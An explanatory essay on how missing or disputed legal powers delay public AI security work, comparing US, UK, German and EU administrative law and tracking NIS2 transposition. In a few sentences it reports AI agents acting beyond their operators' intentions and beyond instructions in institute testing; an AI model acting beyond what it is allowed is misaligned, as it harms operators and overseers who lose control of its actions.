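# How Gaps in Statutory Mandate Delay Public AI Security Capabilities

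## What a legal mandate is and how a gap can cause delay

A mandate is the set of tasks that a legislature or government has given to a public body. In AI security, those tasks include testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, finding computer systems that attackers could break into, and responding to attacks that involved AI. A body also needs a legal basis for each task, which is a rule in a constitution, statute or other legal source that permits the body to do it. A body often receives both at once, because one act of parliament can create an agency, list its tasks and authorize it to carry them out. But a minister may also announce that an agency will scan hospital networks for weaknesses before any law allows its staff to access them. A mandate gap exists when people expect a public body to perform a function but its legal basis for doing so is missing, disputed or expired.

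Gaps in a legal mandate clearly can delay public work on AI security. It is harder to establish how much delay they cause, because funding, staff shortages, politics and the choices of AI companies also cause delays, and outsiders cannot easily tell why an agency is late.

### Tasks, powers and budgets

A task is a job a body has to do. A power is legal authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, or to compel someone else. A budget is money the body may spend on the job. A food inspector has the task of checking kitchens, the power to enter a restaurant even if the owner objects, and a budget that pays for the visit. Without the power, the inspector can still check any kitchen whose owner agrees.

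Government announcements tend to mix tasks and budgets with legal powers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in September 2026 how the government was responding to a summer of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. The government had set tasks and a budget by committing £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations running critical services such as health and energy to manage cyber threats. Imposing that requirement takes legal power, which funding cannot replace. The incident-response team may not need new powers if it only helps organisations that ask, but it would need them if ministers expected it to enter a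 victim's network uninvited or order a developer to shut down an agent.

### The institutes and the laws behind them

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Some countries call theirs an AI safety institute, as Britain did when it set up the first one in 2023. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation inside a government department and says it has more than 100 technical staff. It mainly studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its US counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI reported that an international network of these institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to develop common practice in evaluation.

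A government can create an institute of this kind by executive decision alone, but powers over outsiders usually come from a statute. Many statutes leave the detail to delegated legislation, which is rules that ministers or agencies make under authority the statute grants. A statute can therefore establish a power some time before anyone can use it.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, its current mandate, is a regulation. An EU directive sets a result and a deadline, and each state must then adopt national law to achieve that result, a step known as transposition. A national authority whose powers depend on a directive, such as the 2022 directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors (NIS2), therefore has to wait for the EU's legislators to adopt the directive and then for its own legislators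 to transpose it.

### A ladder of functions

How much legal authority a public body needs depends on the AI security work it does. Ranked roughly from least to most authority needed, this work includes publishing research, testing models by agreement, receiving confidential data, scanning other people's systems, compelling access to a model, and stopping a release. National law can change the order.

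A government that can lawfully employ researchers can usually let them publish, because publishing research takes nothing from anyone. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years of its founding. The same reasoning applies to advice. ENISA (2026) took its note on cybersecurity and frontier AI from a first internal draft on 4 May to publication in July. It could do this so quickly partly because the note is for information only and nobody is obliged to follow it.

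Testing by agreement needs little more legal authority, because the developer consents to it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set up the British institute (AISI) on this basis. AISI was to run evaluations, but it was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. This arrangement can give a government early access to a model without giving it a say in the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI then launched the model about two weeks before AISI published its findings.

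An institute can test open-weight models without an agreement because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. But AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an institute that could test only open models would see new cyber capabilities roughly that late.

When a company shares confidential data with a public body, the company must be legally free to hand it over, and the public body must be legally free to hold it and, often, to pass it on. The company's consent may not be enough, since the data can concern its customers. The UK government planned for its institute's information channels to be voluntary and subject to existing privacy and data rules. It also noted that competition law and worries about intellectual property can limit what firms tell one another.

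Scanning means probing computers over the internet for known weaknesses. Many countries make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Looking only at what a system exposes to the internet may be legal, but testing whether a weakness actually lets an intruder in may break the law. Consent is of limited help, because an agency that wants to scan a whole country's critical systems cannot ask every owner and may not know who they are. Demand for scanning is still growing. ENISA wrote that scanning of critical infrastructure by national computer security incident response teams "becomes even more relevant" as AI speeds up attacks.

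If a developer refuses access to a model, officials need a legal power to compel it, with rules on what they may demand, how they must protect the model and what happens if the developer still refuses. Stopping a release is a greater interference because it keeps a company from offering a product at all, so legislatures will probably require officials to meet a legal test and give the company a route of appeal.

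A function's place on this ladder is not a measure of its usefulness. Over much of the ladder, a body that lacks a legal power can still act by agreement, but it then depends on the other side, which can refuse, set terms or take its time. When a developer takes three months to grant access, the company's choice caused the wait, but a power to compel access might have ended it. Both explanations are accurate, so an analyst who gives only one has already partly decided how much the law matters.

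### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind of mandate gap is a missing legal power. For example, a ministry expects its institute to examine every frontier model before release, but a developer refuses and no statute requires it to cooperate. Unless the developer changes its mind, only a new law can close the gap. A missing power is a mandate gap only if the government expects the institute to do the work that requires it. In 2023 the UK government said it was not responsible for release decisions, so its institute's lack of power to stop a release was then a design choice. It would become a mandate gap once ministers or Parliament began to rely on the institute to stop releases.

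Sometimes a power exists, but two bodies dispute who holds it. A telecoms regulator and an intelligence agency might each claim that handling attacks by AI agents is its job, or each might insist that it is the other's. A court or a cabinet can often settle the dispute without new legislation. Until then, cautious officials may hold back because they fear a judge will later annul what they did.

The law can also stop an agency from receiving data it needs. An agency may have its task, its powers and a full staff, and still not receive the logs of an attack on a hospital because they contain patient records. A single exemption may fix this, but the obstacle is often hard to notice early enough, since it may appear only when somebody first tries to send the logs.

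Finally, a power can expire. Legislatures sometimes add a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless they renew it, to force a review. If the power lapses, trained staff with working systems must stop at once. They can restart almost as quickly when the power returns, if they have not left for other jobs.

ENISA uses the term "Authority Gap" for a different problem, in which approval boards inside organisations cannot authorise a software fix in the few minutes that an automated attack leaves them. Such internal procedures also slow public bodies, but a legislature cannot solve that problem by granting a power.

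### Why the delays do not simply add up

Authority delay is the time from official recognition of a need until the necessary legal power takes effect. Build-up delay is the time needed to put staff, money, systems and agreements in place, whatever the law says. The total delay is the sum of the two only if one starts when the other ends.

Suppose a government decides that a national agency should scan critical systems for weaknesses that AI tools can exploit. The law takes 24 months to come into force, and hiring, equipment and agreements take 15 months. If the agency cannot begin preparing until the law is in force, the capability arrives after 39 months. If the agency had held the power from the start, the capability would have arrived after 15 months, so the law adds 24. If the agency prepares while the law is being passed, the capability arrives after 24 months and the law adds only 9.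 Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. For instance, an agency can recruit a team and write its software early, but cannot try the system on live networks until it has the power.

| Invented example: 24 months for the law, 15 for build-up | Capability arrives after | Months the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| All preparation waits for the law | 39 months | 24 |
| 10 months of preparation come first, 5 wait for the law | 29 months | 14 |
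| All preparation runs alongside the law | 24 months | 9 |

The delay the law adds equals the authority delay minus whatever preparation the agency completes in the meantime, and is never less than zero. If the table's figures were reversed, with 15 months for the law and 24 for build-up, and the two ran fully in parallel, the law would add no delay.

The delay also cannot be divided cleanly between the two obstacles. In the fully parallel case, an instant law would save 9 of the 24 months, while instant hiring would save none, because the staff would still have to wait for the law. Both obstacles are in place during the other 15 months, so removing only one would not save that time. A statement such as "the law caused 40 per cent of the delay" therefore means little without an account of what else would have been ready, and when.

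The length of an authority delay also depends on the starting date. Official recognition might mean a minister's speech, a bill or a warning from the security services. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes one such warning from June 2026, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said of AI's effect on cyber operations, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Counting from that alert gives a longer delay than counting from the first draft of a law. For an expired power, the sensible starting date is the day it lapsed. Politics can also be part of the delay. A bill may take two years because it is difficult to draft or because ministers set it aside for 18 months, and readers can't tell which from the dates alone.

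Build-up delay can continue long after the law is settled. ENISA warned that mandatory incident reporting, combined with AI-driven attacks, could produce more reports than national authorities can handle. One organisation told the agency that its count of catalogued software vulnerabilities had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools. Work can also stop for reasons unrelated to law or money. According to Narayan, AISI halted all relevant activity after detecting that AI agents had acted beyond their instructions in its own testing.

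A delay of months matters because these capabilities change within months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time human experts need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded the trend. At that pace, the length would double nearly twice in 9 months and about five times in 24, though AISI presents the trend as a description of the past and had few very long tasks to fit it to. AISI's tests on simulated networks also show rapid progress. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported in April the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two models, with their safeguards off,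 had beaten a far better protected network in every completed run. Constantin noted that this second network had taken five months to build.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Comparative administrative law, the study of how different legal systems authorise and limit public bodies, can establish which functions need a statute and what an agency may do while it waits for one, but not how many months the delay lasts. Transposition timelines, which show when countries wrote an EU directive into national law, give delays in months for many countries at once because every member state has the same deadline. But they record when a law came into force, which may be well before or after an authority could do the work, and a law may be late because of an election or a crowded parliamentary calendar.

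Case reports from cyber agencies and AI institutes give more direct evidence of how a missing power causes delay. A good report shows what was ready and what was still missing on the day an agency gained a power, which the invented example assumes is known. But there are few cases, and agencies that want more powers have a reason to blame delays on the lack of them. Comparisons of the same function with and without legal authority are the closest thing to a test. If two bodies with similar money and staff attempt the same job and only one has the power, the difference in timing is some evidence of the law's effect. In practice, the body with more legal power often has more money as well, so researchers have to account for budgets before attributing the difference to the statute.

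## What administrative law requires before an agency may act

A core idea of the rule of law is that a government must have a legal basis for its actions, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Sixth Report*. Legal systems differ on what counts as a basis. A US federal agency needs a statute, while a British minister can sometimes rely on judge-made common law. In Germany much depends on whether the action affects someone's fundamental rights, and in the European Union on what the member states agreed in the treaties. An AI security body may therefore be free to start work in one country but have to wait for legislation before doing the same work in another.

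### United States

US federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. The case usually cited for this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted state regulators to use its accounting rules for ageing equipment when they set prices for calls within their states. Its supporters argued that the states' own rules would discourage investment, and that Congress had created the FCC to secure an efficient national network. But the statute that created the FCC also denied it jurisdiction over service within a state. The Court held that this limit outweighed the statute's general purpose, because an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power.

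A US agency with a broad duty to promote secure AI would face the same difficulty. The duty might well cover research and advice, but it would probably not let the agency demand a model from an unwilling developer.

Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court has also read general wording more strictly when an agency claims a large new power. The case concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited carbon dioxide from power plants. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base such limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Earlier rules had assumed that each plant would run more cleanly, but the 2015 rule assumed that companies would shift generation from coal to gas and renewables, cutting coal's share of US electricity from 38% to 27% by 2030. The majority held that a merely plausible reading of the text was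 not enough to support so large a change. In extraordinary cases of great economic and political significance, an agency must show "clear congressional authorization", a requirement that lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, listed warning signs including vague wording, an old statute aimed at a different problem, a power the agency has never claimed, and a mismatch between the action and the agency's expertise. He accepted that old statutes can sometimes cover situations nobody foresaw. Even so, an order to take an AI model off the market under a general statute on communications or product safety would probably show several of these signs.

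Urgency does not seem to help an agency much. Two of the majority's examples came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Court rejected the public health agency's national halt to evictions and a workplace safety agency rule requiring 84 million people to be vaccinated or tested weekly. An agency's lawyers also cannot easily predict which cases count as extraordinary. *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions*, a commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the judgment gave lower courts little guidance.

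For four decades, US courts often accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible, even when the judges would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference after the 1984 case that began it, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, including how far an agency's powers reach. They may still give weight to the agency's view, and Congress may still grant an agency discretion, which courts must respect within its limits. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. But an agency with a doubtful mandate can no longer rely on a merely reasonable interpretation to protect it in court, so it can either ask Congress for clearer language or act and risk losing a legal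 challenge.

Emergency powers are an uncertain way around the problem. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency statute did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three of the six also said that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but this view lacked a majority because the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. The statute lets a president who has declared an emergency block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Its text would therefore support an order against a foreign developer's model more firmly than it supported the tariffs, but would give very little support to an order against a model with no foreign interest.

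Voluntary testing raises few of these problems. The stricter reading applies when an agency claims extraordinary regulatory power, and an agency that tests a model with the developer's agreement is not regulating anyone.

### United Kingdom

British ministers start from a more permissive position. In Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner (1979), a man suspected of handling stolen goods sued over the tapping of his telephone, which no statute expressly authorised. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found that tapping of this kind needed no authorisation and was lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". Post Office staff had made the recording from wires outside Malone's premises, so nobody had trespassed, and English law recognised no general right of privacy. Eight days later the home secretary, Merlyn Rees, told MPs that the judge had found interception under a minister's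 warrant not illegal under English law (Hansard, 1979).

Officials had held a similar view since at least 1945, when Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter, gave advice on ministers' powers. He advised that a minister acts for the Crown and may use any of its powers unless a statute prevents it, while a body created by statute has only the powers its statute gives it. Over time officials turned this advice into the "Ram doctrine", under which ministers can do anything a private person can do unless legislation limits them. In 2003 a minister defended the doctrine as "a well-established principle of constitutional law" (Hansard, 2003).

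The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament*, a 2013 inquiry into ministers acting before Parliament has passed the relevant law, rejected as inaccurate the doctrine that ministers may do anything a private individual may do unless the law forbids it. Unlike private individuals, ministers must respect human rights, may not act irrationally, and spend public money. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, told the committee that Whitehall had fabricated the doctrine out of a much more modest memorandum. Witnesses disagreed about the extent of ministers' common-law powers. Some thought these cover only supporting acts such as signing contracts and paying rent, while the attorney general thought they reach further.

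The cases the committee reviewed suggest that ministers can do a good deal without statutory authority. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed a minister to keep a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one. In 2008, in a case brought by Shrewsbury and Atcham council, it allowed a minister to begin reorganising local government before Parliament had enacted the necessary powers. Lord Justice Carnwath, who sat in the 2008 case, doubted the reasoning of the earlier one but accepted that it bound the court.

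The 2008 ruling matters for delay because it suggests that British officials may hire staff, write software and negotiate agreements while a bill is still in Parliament.

The limits are clearest in the UK Supreme Court's *R (New London College) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). The Home Office licensed colleges to sponsor foreign students under guidance that it had never put before Parliament. Two colleges that had lost or failed to obtain the necessary status challenged the scheme. Lord Sumption, writing for four of the five judges, held that without specific statutory authority a minister cannot adopt measures that are coercive or that infringe people's legal rights. He found that the scheme passed this test because no college had to take part, though he accepted that some might be unable to operate without a licence.

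A British government could probably run a model-testing scheme on the same legal basis, and might attach commercial advantages to it, such as eligibility for public contracts. However, Sumption treated the vetting of colleges as incidental to the minister's statutory job of controlling immigration and left the wider common-law question open. Carnwath, by then on the Supreme Court, wanted to tie the scheme to one section of the immigration statute. An AI institute without a parent statute has no statutory job that its testing could support, so it would have to rely more heavily on the disputed common-law power.

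Legislation can also narrow what a government may do. The attorney general told the Lords committee that the Crown cannot use its common-law powers in an area where a statutory power exists. If Parliament turned a ministerial institute into a separate statutory body, the new body would have the powers listed in the Act but not the Crown's more flexible ones.

### The European human-rights test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and a public authority may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law". In Malone v United Kingdom (1984), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Malone and explained that this phrase requires the interference to have some basis in national law, not just that no law forbids it. People must be able to find that law, and it must be precise enough for them to foresee, with advice if necessary,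 how it may affect them. For secret powers, the law must indicate the scope of officials' discretion and how they are to use it, clearly enough to protect people against arbitrary treatment.

In Britain, the home secretary personally approved each warrant, warrants lasted at most two months unless renewed, and the government had published its procedures. The court still found a violation because nobody could tell with reasonable certainty which of these safeguards were legal rules and which the government could change at will. Internal policy may therefore fail the test even when it is good and public.

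The test matters to AI security bodies when their work involves personal data or private communications, for example when they collect logs from a hacked hospital. It matters much less when they run a chemistry questionnaire on a model that its developer has handed over.

The case also provides an unusually complete record of an authority delay. In February 1979 Megarry wrote that telephone tapping "cries out for legislation". In April 1980 the home secretary announced that the government would not legislate, arguing that a statute would let courts inquire into secret operations and so make them less useful. A royal commission recommended a statute in January 1981, but ministers did not adopt the proposal. The Strasbourg judgment came in August 1984, and the Interception of Communications Act 1985 took effect in April 1986. Just over seven years passed between Megarry's remark and the date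 the Act took effect, but only the last 20 months followed the ruling that forced the government to legislate. For most of the delay the government did not want a law, and tapping continued throughout.

### Germany

German law distinguishes an agency's tasks from its powers more sharply than British law does. Under the reservation of statute, the executive may not interfere with a person's fundamental rights unless a statute permits it. A provision that only assigns an agency a task does not grant that permission. The Federal Constitutional Court has also held that parliament must decide essential matters itself, above all those that affect fundamental rights. If a statute authorises ministers to make delegated legislation, Article 80 of the constitution requires it to specify the content, purpose and extent of that authority.

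These rules leave room for new technology. In its 1978 Kalkar decision, the Constitutional Court upheld the open wording of a statute under which officials had licensed an experimental nuclear reactor. The statute required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology but did not list them. The court reasoned that a fixed list would soon have fallen behind the science and protected people less well. The German parliament could do the same for AI by deciding who may order a model withdrawn and on what grounds, while leaving the technical tests to an agency.

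The government can also publish some damaging information without a special statute. In 2002 the same court approved an official list of wines that contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical. It held that a competent authority acting within its task did not infringe the bottlers' freedom of occupation by publishing accurate information about a market. An institute that publishes accurate safety results for a named AI model could make a similar argument, though the argument would be weaker if the institute's real aim was to drive the product off the market.

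### European Union

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties. A new EU body therefore needs a treaty article that supports its creation. Britain unsuccessfully challenged the founding of ENISA in court on this ground. Another limit applies when EU legislators assign decisions to an agency instead of to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

The limit on what EU institutions may delegate goes back to Meroni v High Authority (1958). The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private-law bodies run a levy scheme for scrap metal, and an Italian steelmaker objected to what they charged. The European Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check, but not a broad discretion that amounts to making policy.

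For many years officials and scholars read Meroni as a serious obstacle to strong EU agencies. The court relaxed it in 2014, in case C-270/12. Britain had challenged a regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) during a threat to financial stability. The court upheld the power, against an adviser's recommendation, because legislators had limited it. ESMA could act only if the threat crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures lapsed unless renewed.

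An EU agency could probably receive a similar emergency power over AI models if legislators set out the conditions in as much detail. The AI Act of 2024 instead gives enforcement over general-purpose models to the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, so the Meroni limit hardly applies.

### Three functions under four systems

The table applies these rules to three functions from different rungs of the ladder: testing with the developer's consent, scanning only what a computer exposes to the internet, and issuing a withdrawal order that binds a developer who objects. Courts have not ruled on most of these situations, so several entries are inferences from the cases above.

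| System | Voluntary model testing | Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems | Ordering a model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A statutory task that covers research or evaluation | A statutory task, plus compliance with computer-crime law | Clear authorisation from Congress |
| United Kingdom | No statute for a minister's department; a statutory body must find it among its functions | Possibly no new statute for exposed services; a statute for entering a system | An Act of Parliament |
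| Germany | A task and a budget, if the tests involve no personal data | A statute, because scans can touch data and communications rights | A statute that sets the conditions, or directly applicable EU law |
| European Union | A treaty basis and a task in the body's founding law | For national response teams, NIS2 and the national law that transposes it | The AI Act, which gives the Commission this power over general-purpose models |

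In all four systems, an agency needs little more than an assigned task and money to begin voluntary testing, so a missing statute is a poor explanation for a government's failure to do so. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model requires legislation in all four. The EU already has such legislation in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2026. The Commission can now require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

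The legal systems differ most on scanning. In 2021, Germany's parliament gave the federal cybersecurity office an express power to scan. NIS2 allows national response teams to run non-intrusive scans of the publicly accessible systems of the organisations it covers. In Britain, the main legal risk comes from the ban on unauthorised access in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. US computer-crime law exempts lawfully authorised protective work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. A civilian agency cannot assume that the exemption covers it, and even an agency that qualifies must show that its work was lawfully authorised.

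### When courts found the legal basis too thin

Agencies do sometimes act first and let the courts decide. Three European cases about police and welfare technology show what can follow.

Since 2017, police in the German state of Hesse had used a data-analysis platform built on software from the US company Palantir to search for links between people, places and events across separate police databases. Hesse and Hamburg both had statutes authorizing this kind of analysis, though Hamburg had not yet used its power. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found both statutes unconstitutional. It reasoned that automated analysis can reveal new and intrusive information about people, including people who have done nothing wrong, and so interferes with their rights separately from the original collection of the data. The statutes set almost no limits on the kinds of data or methods of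 analysis, and let police use the tool to prevent crimes even when there was no sufficiently specific danger.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once. It let Hesse's police keep using their platform until the end of September 2023, under narrower conditions. Hesse's parliament passed a revised law that summer, within five months of the ruling. The defect therefore restricted the work without stopping it, largely because the judges wrote temporary rules themselves.

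The British case concerned live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. South Wales Police had tried it on the streets since 2017, relying on their common-law powers and on data-protection law. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal held in Bridges that this use was not in accordance with the law, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on privacy or checked the software for bias by race or sex.

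None of these faults required a new Act of Parliament, since clearer published policies could fix the legal framework. Yet the force stopped its live deployments until 2022, the year the national police college issued guidance. The pause covered much of the pandemic, when streets were emptier and police had other priorities, so the whole period should not be counted as time needed to rewrite policies.

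A Dutch statute expressly authorised SyRI, a system that combined records on matters such as benefits, tax and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. More detailed rules had applied since 2014. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not decide whether the law was precise enough to count as a legal basis. It found a breach because the government kept the risk model secret, so neither the people flagged nor a court could check how it worked, and because the safeguards were too weak for the degree of intrusion into private life. The government did not appeal and abandoned the system, so the case does not show how long it would have taken to repair the legislation.

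SyRI shows that a delay caused by missing legal authority does not necessarily end when a statute takes effect. The Dutch government held its statutory power for six years, then lost it because of how legislators had designed it.

The Clean Power Plan was a worse failure in one respect, since it never took effect despite the years the EPA spent defending it. The EPA issued the plan in 2015, the Supreme Court suspended it before any lower court had ruled on it, a new administration repealed it, and the final judgment came in 2022. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, pointed out that the power industry had meanwhile met the plan's national emissions target through market forces alone.

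These cases cover only disputes that reached court, so they are poor evidence of how often a weak legal basis causes trouble. Many agencies act on doubtful authority and nobody sues. Others hold back because their lawyers advise it, and the resulting delay leaves little public trace because no court rules on the matter. This caution may cause more delay than all the judgments together, but its effect cannot be measured from case law.

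### Whether the requirements cost too much

In *West Virginia v. EPA*, Justices Gorsuch and Kagan disagreed about whether strict requirements suit a government that faces new problems. Gorsuch argued that elected representatives should make the rules that govern society, and that the Constitution does not let regulations replace statutes, even when Congress is slow and the executive may be tempted to act alone. Kagan replied that Congress gives expert agencies broad powers because it "knows what it doesn't and can't know when it drafts a statute" and wants them to be able to respond to new and large problems. She argued that a court that refuses to apply broad words to such problems overrides the legislature's choice while claiming to protect it.

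Kagan's objection is especially strong for AI because models can gain important abilities faster than a legislature can pass a bill. If American courts insist on specific wording for each large new power, Congress will have to foresee the problem or legislate after it appears. The German approach in Kalkar reduces this problem because parliament settles the main question and technical standards can change with the science. *Loper Bright* does not prevent Congress from doing something similar, provided it grants the discretion clearly.

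Britain's experience with telephone tapping offers some support for the case for legislation. The home secretary's main argument against it in 1980 was that it would make interception less useful, because courts could then examine it. Britain has regulated interception by statute since 1986, and its police and intelligence agencies have continued to use it. Megarry thought that effective and independent safeguards would prevent some cases of excessive zeal and reassure people who feared abuse. A body that handles companies' unreleased models and hospitals' attack logs also needs such trust, because much of its work depends on people who could refuse to cooperate.

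Some legal requirements take almost no time to meet. The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that a government acting ahead of Parliament always state which power it believes authorises it to act. A minister who cannot name such a power discovers the problem before spending money on a system that a court may stop. Other requirements, such as lengthy consultation, delay agencies that already have all the power they need. Scholars dispute whether such procedures weaken the state more than they protect the public.

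The objection about delay is therefore strongest for compulsory powers over new technology, and weakest for testing by agreement, which these requirements barely affect. Even for compulsory powers, the legal rule does not determine how long the delay lasts. In 1972 West Germany's Constitutional Court held that prison staff needed a statute to interfere with prisoners' letters, and it gave parliament until autumn 1973 to pass one. The prison act took effect in January 1977, nearly five years after the ruling. Hesse's parliament fixed its police law in under five months. Both legislatures had to satisfy the same court on the same principle, and both had a deadline, so the principle explains why each needed a law but not why one took more than ten times as long.

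## Transposition timelines and what they measure

The rulings on German prisons and on Hesse's police each gave one parliament a deadline for one law. An EU directive sets the same deadline for all 27 member states, and the European Commission publishes the steps it takes against governments that miss it. These dates allow a much wider comparison of how long legislatures take to complete the same task.

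NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, is the most relevant case for AI security because it covers the national bodies that look for vulnerable systems and receive reports of attacks. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose it. In early December 2026, France, Ireland and Spain still appeared to have no complete national law.

### From a missed deadline to a fine

A government that adopts a law to carry out a directive must notify the Commission of the text. If the deadline passes without complete notification, the Commission can open an infringement procedure by sending a letter of formal notice. In the NIS2 cases, governments had two months to respond to this letter. If the Commission is not satisfied with the response, it may send a reasoned opinion, which explains why it considers the country in breach and sets a final deadline for compliance. After that, it may refer the country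 to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission decides whether and when to take each step.

For most breaches of EU law, the court can fine a country only if it has ignored an earlier judgment. The Commission can seek penalties sooner when a government fails to notify transposition measures. It can request them in its first referral, usually as a lump sum and a daily payment until the country complies. The court may not exceed the amount the Commission requests.

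The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that governments rarely pay fines, because they tend to legislate while the case is pending and the Commission then withdraws it. But passing a law late does not always prevent a fine. In March 2025 the court ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a whistleblower directive, although the German law had been in force since July 2023.

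### The NIS2 record

| Step | Date | Days after the deadline | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition deadline | 17 October 2024 | 0 | 27 |
| Letters of formal notice | 28 November 2024 | 42 | 23 |
| Reasoned opinions | 7 May 2025 | 202 | 19 |
| Referral to court | 8 July 2026 | 629 | 4 |

The European Commission's *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2* (2024) lists every member state except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania. Of those 23, Greece, Malta, Romania and Slovakia received letters but no reasoned opinion. Fifteen more avoided court over the following 14 months. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) names the four taken to court as Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, and says the Commission asked for both a lump sum and daily penalties.

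Lateness on this scale is common. Strategic Energy reported letters to 26 of the 27 member states over a 2023 directive on renewable energy. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026) reports letters to 22 over a banking directive due in January 2026. The 23 letters over NIS2 are therefore weak evidence that cybersecurity law is unusually hard to pass.

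NIS2 made slower progress than two other directives in the months after the letters. The number of countries the Commission was pursuing over NIS2 fell from 23 to 19 in 160 days. Over a similar period in 2026, the number fell from 20 to 10 for a directive on intelligent transport systems and from 10 to 6 for one on asbestos. NIS2 probably took longer because governments had to organise supervision across 18 sectors. The directive's wording may also have contributed. The Record reported that the Commission proposed amendments in January 2026 to make NIS2 clearer, and that officials blamed its lack of clarity for some of the delay.

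The number of countries counted as late depends on the definition of "late". Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025), published in August, omitted Germany and Austria, whose parliaments did not pass their main NIS2 laws until the end of that year.

### Why four countries were so late

In France, President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and the government approved its NIS2 bill only two days before the deadline. The Senate passed the bill in March 2025, and a committee of the National Assembly finished examining it that September. The full Assembly did not vote for another 14 months. *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France* (Boero, 2026) attributed another postponement in October 2026 to a crowded agenda and a disagreement over encryption. The security services opposed a clause,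 added by the Senate, to stop the state from forcing encrypted messaging services to build in weaknesses.

On 17 November 2026 the Assembly passed the bill by 464 votes to 64, with 16 abstentions, according to the official figures in Lampions' *L'Assemblée a tranché* (2026). A majority that large suggests few deputies objected to the main cybersecurity duties. The bill seems to have been delayed by a lack of parliamentary time and of agreement on a related subject. After the vote, LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reported that deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text.

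Ireland's government published an outline of its bill at the end of August 2024, about seven weeks before the deadline. A general election was held that November, and in 2025 responsibility for the subject moved to the justice ministry. The cabinet approved publication of the full bill only in late 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*, dated 2 December. In July the responsible minister had expected to notify the Commission by the end of the year, but meeting that date would now give parliament less than a month to pass the bill. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) indicates what further delay could cost.

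The bill also gives Ireland's cyber centre a statutory basis, which made the government's task larger than transposing NIS2 alone. It divides NIS2 supervision among twelve authorities. Irish ministers can transpose many directives through delegated legislation, as they did in 2018 for the earlier cybersecurity directive. A narrower measure of that kind might have come sooner, though it is uncertain whether it could have supported such a large system of supervision and penalties.

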